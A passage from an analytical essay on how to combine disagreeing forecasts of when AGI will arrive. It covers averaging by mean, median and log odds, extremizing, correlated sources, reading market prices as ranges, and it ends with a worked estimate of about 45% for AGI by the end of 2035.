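With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the four AI results from the tournament are equivalent to 1.6 independent results. The later results, on coding, METR's time horizon and AI forecasting, are also correlated with these, since they too come from a few years in which AI advanced quickly. Anyone who always predicted fast progress would have done well on nearly all of them. There has been no comparable slowdown since 2022, so we don't know which of the optimists would have predicted one.

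The whole record can reasonably be treated as two or three independent tests. On AI, they slightly favour the specialists over the superforecasters of 2022, but the climate results suggest that this advantage may not extend to other subjects. They don't favour today's specialists over today's superforecasters. The two groups differed most on METR's horizon, where the superforecasters expected faster progress.

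The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the five domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Unless AGI comes early, the 2030 results therefore won't help much in deciding which group to believe on 2050.

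## How to combine the forecasts

No track record yet shows whose forecasts about the 2030s to trust, so anyone who needs a probability has to combine forecasts that disagree. Averaging them is a reasonable start. Because the Brier score, where lower is better, squares the error, the averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores. If two people say 20% and 80% and the event happens, they score 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.34, while their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. This holds only if everyone is forecasting the same event, and making sure of that takes more work than the averaging.

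### One event and one date

Suppose the question is whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a human costs. Each forecast then has to be converted into a probability that AI will meet this definition by that date.

The panel's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying by the 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. If the 20% is spread evenly from spring 2026 to the end of 2039, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 is 14%.

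Multiplying a panel's medians is only approximate, because different people can be in the middle on each question:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 29% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 29% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own probabilities is 29%. Multiplying medians is exact when the people who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest, because the same person then gives the median answer to both questions. Organisers could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

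Other forecasts are conditional. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of AI automating all white-collar work before 2028 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The midpoint is 50%. If half of the remaining probability falls between 2028 and the end of 2035, the chance of automation by the end of 2035 is 75%, assuming no slowdown. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown, and a slowdown would cut the 75% to 50%, the unconditional probability is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%.

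The same arithmetic converts between definitions. The Metaculus quartiles for general AI imply a 72% chance that a system will pass the site's tests by the end of 2035. Those tests involve passing exams and building a model car, whereas the panel's event requires outperforming professionals at their jobs. Suppose the panel's event has a 70% chance of happening by then if a system has passed the tests, and a 20% chance if none has. The converted forecast is 0.72 × 70% + 0.28 × 20% = 56%. The 70% and 20% are guesses, but using the 72% unconverted would amount to guessing 100% and 0%.

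### Prices as ranges

A market price enters the combined forecast as a range of probabilities because traders have no reason to correct a price inside the no-trade band. If a dollar at settlement is worth D today, then at a price of p, traders could all share a belief in any probability from 1 − (1 − p)/D to p/D.

In June 2026 Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI by the end of 2030 cost 73 cents. Given Kalshi's 3.5% interest, and assuming that the contract pays only at the deadline, traders who could earn 4% elsewhere might put the probability anywhere from 72% to 75%, and traders who could earn 10% in shares might put it anywhere from 64% to 96%. It is sensible to do the whole calculation twice, once with each end of the range. This price is also suitable only for forecasting announcements, because a company can announce AGI without having built it.

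### Mean, median or log odds

If three sources give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 40%, the mean and the median are both 25%. The log odds of the three forecasts, ln(p/(1 − p)), are −2.20, −1.10 and −0.41. These average −1.23, which converts back to a probability of 23%.

The choice of method matters more when one source is extreme. If the lowest forecast were 0.1% instead of 10%, the mean would be 22% and the median still 25%, but the log-odds average would be 6%. On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 0.1% is as big a step as going from 50% to 9%. Giving extreme forecasts this much influence is appropriate when the people who make them have good reason to be confident. But someone who gives AGI a 0.1% chance by 2035 may be overconfident.

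The mean suits sources that rely on rival theories. If each of the three sources is equally likely to have the right theory, the probability of the event is the mean of their forecasts. The median protects against typing errors and manipulation, but it ignores how far the other forecasts are from it.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared these rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better.

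| Rule | Every forecast counts equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Average log odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Average log odds, extremized away from 50% by about 1.5 | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Average log odds, extremized away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Averaging the forecasts' log odds beat taking their mean by 0.006 to 0.008. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every method of combining them by about twice as much, so replacing an old forecast with a new one probably helps more than finding the best formula. The AGI forecasts were made months apart, and expectations changed a lot in between.

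### When to extremize

Extremizing multiplies the average log odds by a factor above 1. With a factor of 1.5, the average for the three forecasts goes from −1.23 to −1.85, and the pooled probability falls from 23% to 14%. The result can be close to the lowest forecast even though the other two are much higher.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example of why extremizing can be right. Someone picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed coin, flips it, and gets heads. A forecaster who sees this should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If two forecasters saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips of the same coin, and both landed heads, the best combined forecast is 4/5. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so you can't tell from the forecasts alone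 whether to extremize.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives a second reason, besides separate information, to move an average forecast further from 50%. Someone whose evidence supports 99% can err upwards by only one point but downwards by many, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. Using the median avoids this problem but not the effect of separate information, because each forecaster stays closer to 50% when she knows that others may have seen evidence she hasn't.

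The researchers tested the idea on 80 questions from the first year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The best factor for the mean was 2.43 among people who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question and 3.08 among the rest. For the median, the best factors were 1.78 and 2.34, respectively. Extremizing cut the Brier score of the less expert group's mean from 0.196 to 0.139. But they chose the factors after they knew the answers, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new questions. They also mention later cases in which the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

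In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a similar method on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. It was more accurate than several common rules for combining forecasts. According to Sevilla, the best factor in that research could have been anywhere from 1.16 to 3.92. With sources at 10%, 25% and 40%, factors in that range give combined forecasts from 19% down to less than 1%.

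There is a further choice, which can even reverse the direction of the adjustment. Multiplying log odds by 1.5 moves the forecast away from 50%, which makes sense if the forecasters would all have said 50% before looking at any evidence. If they would have said 10%, their average of 23% means that the evidence raised their probabilities, and extremizing should raise the answer further. The general formula is

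b + a × (average log odds − b),

where b is the log odds of the starting probability and a is the factor. With a starting probability of 10% and a factor of 1.5, the three forecasts give 32% instead of 14%.

In Sevilla's comparison, the best starting point was 36%, the share of the questions that resolved Yes. He knew that share only because the questions had resolved, but it seems to have been fairly stable over time. AGI has no such base rate. The factor in that version came from theoretical work by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, and it approaches 1.73 as the number of forecasters grows. Neyman told Sevilla that the factor should come from data, but AGI forecasts can't yet provide that data.

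### Sources that share information

Suppose n forecasts have errors of equal variance s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of the error in their average is

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of n independent forecasts, each with variance s², has a variance of s²/n. If each pair of forecasts has a correlation of r, the n forecasts are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. The same formula reduced the 2022 tournament's four AI results to the equivalent of 1.6 independent ones. Three sources with a correlation of 0.6 count as 3/2.2, or about 1.4. More sources of the same kind soon add little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

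The model by Satopää and colleagues uses the same expression to calculate how far to extremize, but replaces r with the share of information that two forecasters have in common. Suppose each of three forecasters has 30% of the information that will decide the outcome. The model's factor, on a scale very close to log odds, is about 1.5 if any two have 60% of their information in common, and 1.1 if they have 90% in common. If they have none in common, the factor is nearly 8, because together they would have 90% of the information that will decide the outcome.

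They tried the model on 44 superforecasters' predictions of 123 events. It scored 0.123, compared with 0.128 for averaging log odds and 0.132 for the mean. They add that forecasts from teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing, because team members already share what they know. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) draws the same distinction between close collaborators and people who use widely different sources.

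AGI forecasters share much of their information, because they follow the same news and see each other's forecasts. A forecaster who respects the Metaculus crowd has probably already moved towards its forecast. Extremizing their average would therefore count the same news several times. Staff at AI companies are an exception, since they know things that outsiders don't, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of a company's public forecast reflects that knowledge. It is better not to extremize AGI forecasts without a good reason to think the sources have separate information.

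### Weights from a short record

Better forecasters should count for more, but it takes many resolved questions to identify them. Suppose one source's Brier score is on average 0.02 better than another's, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the average difference after n independent questions is 0.2/√n, so it takes 400 questions for a difference of 0.02 to equal two standard errors.

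AI forecasts fall far short of that. In an early count of 46 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, only 13 had a forecast from a year before they resolved, and only one had a forecast from three years before. On those 13, the forecast that gave more weight to users with good records scored 0.107, while the ordinary crowd forecast scored 0.254 (lower is better). This gives some support for weighting people within a crowd, but it doesn't show how much weight Metaculus should get relative to an expert panel that never answered those questions.

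Weighting some sources slightly more than others makes little difference unless their forecasts are far apart. If three sources give 10%, 25% and 40%, averaging their log odds gives 19% when the lowest forecast has double weight and 26% when the highest does. With so little evidence, it is hard to defend weighting one source more than twice as heavily as another.

Among forecasts based on judgement, Epoch AI's early review of AI timelines gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23. It gave more to Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, and less to the AI Impacts survey and the individual forecasts of Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky. Equal weights would have been 0.20 for each of the five, so Metaculus counted only slightly more than in a plain average.

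### Existing trackers

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts how 13 well-known people, the Metaculus crowd and the company's own team changed their AGI forecasts between 2023 and April 2026. It defines AGI as AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, though the company admits that some of the forecasts fit this definition only loosely.

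A crowd's median forecast can move because different people take part, and following individuals avoids this problem. Everyone on the chart who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. FutureSearch attributes this to rapid progress at Anthropic, so many of them were probably reacting to the same news, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Several of them have also worked together at the AI Futures Project. The chart includes only people who publish precise dates and update them, and they may expect AGI sooner than people who don't.

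Sentinel, a forecasting team, published a smaller aggregate in 2026. Its five forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050 for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no deliberate slowdown and no catastrophe. The team reported the median, 2031, while the mean is about 2036. If one of the three early forecasters had instead said 2038 or later, the median would have been 2038, so the five dates are more informative than the summary. Sentinel listed them only after a reader asked. It also turned down a suggestion to define superintelligence more precisely, saying this wasn't worth the trouble in a regular newsletter. A commenter replied that the choice of definition could move a median date from a few years away to a few centuries away.

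### The spread between sources

A pooled forecast of 40% can mean that everyone forecasts 40%, or that half forecast 10% and half forecast 70%. In the second case, a result that settles their disagreement could move the pooled forecast by 30 points, so a decision-maker has more reason to wait for that result or prepare for both outcomes. The pooled forecast should therefore appear alongside the range of individual forecasts.

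In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers against averaging forecasts as if they were independent. They group experts by what they believe about AI. "Scaling maximalists" think that larger versions of current systems will produce AGI by the early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI needs new ideas and expect it between the 2030s and the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may accept an early date for AGI but expect it to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for several of these futures and agreeing in advance which observations would change the plan, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

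This is a useful way to understand the disagreement, but planners still need a probability. A government that divides its budget between urgent and gradual preparations is already weighting these views implicitly, and it can do so openly by taking a weighted mean. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 40% chance that scaling is enough to reach AGI and a 60% chance that new ideas are needed. If she puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 85% in the first case and 20% in the second, her overall forecast is 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 20% = 46%. If new evidence raised the chance that scaling is enough to 60%, her forecast would rise to 59%. She therefore knows to look for evidence about whether scaling is enough, which she would not learn by averaging published dates.

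The review is less convincing when it argues that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. It calls these methods independent, but the people who answer surveys and forecast on Metaculus have read about the models, and all three methods reflect the same few years of fast progress. The review does recognise a similar problem with company investment, since the companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest forecasts.

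### An estimate for the end of 2035

The table applies these conversions to the forecasts available in November 2026. The panel's superforecasters gave the same 80% as its experts, but their median was three years earlier. Their figure therefore assumes that their lower quartile is also three years earlier.

| Source | Published forecast | Chance of AGI by the end of 2035, on the panel's definition |
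|---|---|---|
| Panel, experts | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 | 14% |
| Panel, superforecasters | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 | 18% |
| Metaculus crowd | Median November 2030, upper quartile October 2036 | 56% |
| AI Futures Project | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown | 70% |

The panel's two groups answered the same survey at the same time and nearly agree, so they are best counted as one source at 16%. The calculation excludes bond yields and share prices because investors could expect AGI as defined here without expecting growth fast enough to have a clear effect on either.

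| Weights | Average log odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, Metaculus and AI Futures Project count once each | 45% | 47% |
| Panel counts twice | 36% | 40% |
| AI Futures Project counts twice | 52% | 53% |
| AI Futures Project left out | 33% | 36% |
| Panel left out | 63% | 63% |

The sources range from 14% to 70%, and averaging their log odds with equal weights gives about 45%. Averaging the probabilities instead changes the estimate by at most four points, while leaving out one source can change it by 18. Extremizing the 45% by a factor of 1.5 gives 43% if the starting point is 50% but 69% if it is 10%, which is another reason not to extremize.

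The panel's figure is the most likely to be out of date, because its members answered before METR's November estimate of faster progress. If they now said 32% instead of 16%, the equal-weight estimate would rise to 53%. The AI Futures Project's figure is the least certain, because it combines the project's published forecast for 2028 with assumptions about what happens afterwards.

Changing the event can make a bigger difference than changing the weights:

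| Event by the end of 2035 | Rough probability |
|---|---|
| Some company announces that it has achieved AGI | At least 64% |
| AI outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work | 45% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 8–16% |

The figure for an announcement is the low end of the range derived from Kalshi's price for 2030, and five more years can only raise the probability. The figure for growth applies a ratio from the 2022 tournament and its follow-up survey, in which superforecasters thought such growth about a fifth as likely as AGI and specialists about a third as likely. The growth figure is probably too high, because those forecasts covered twenty more years for growth than for AGI, whereas here both have the same deadline.
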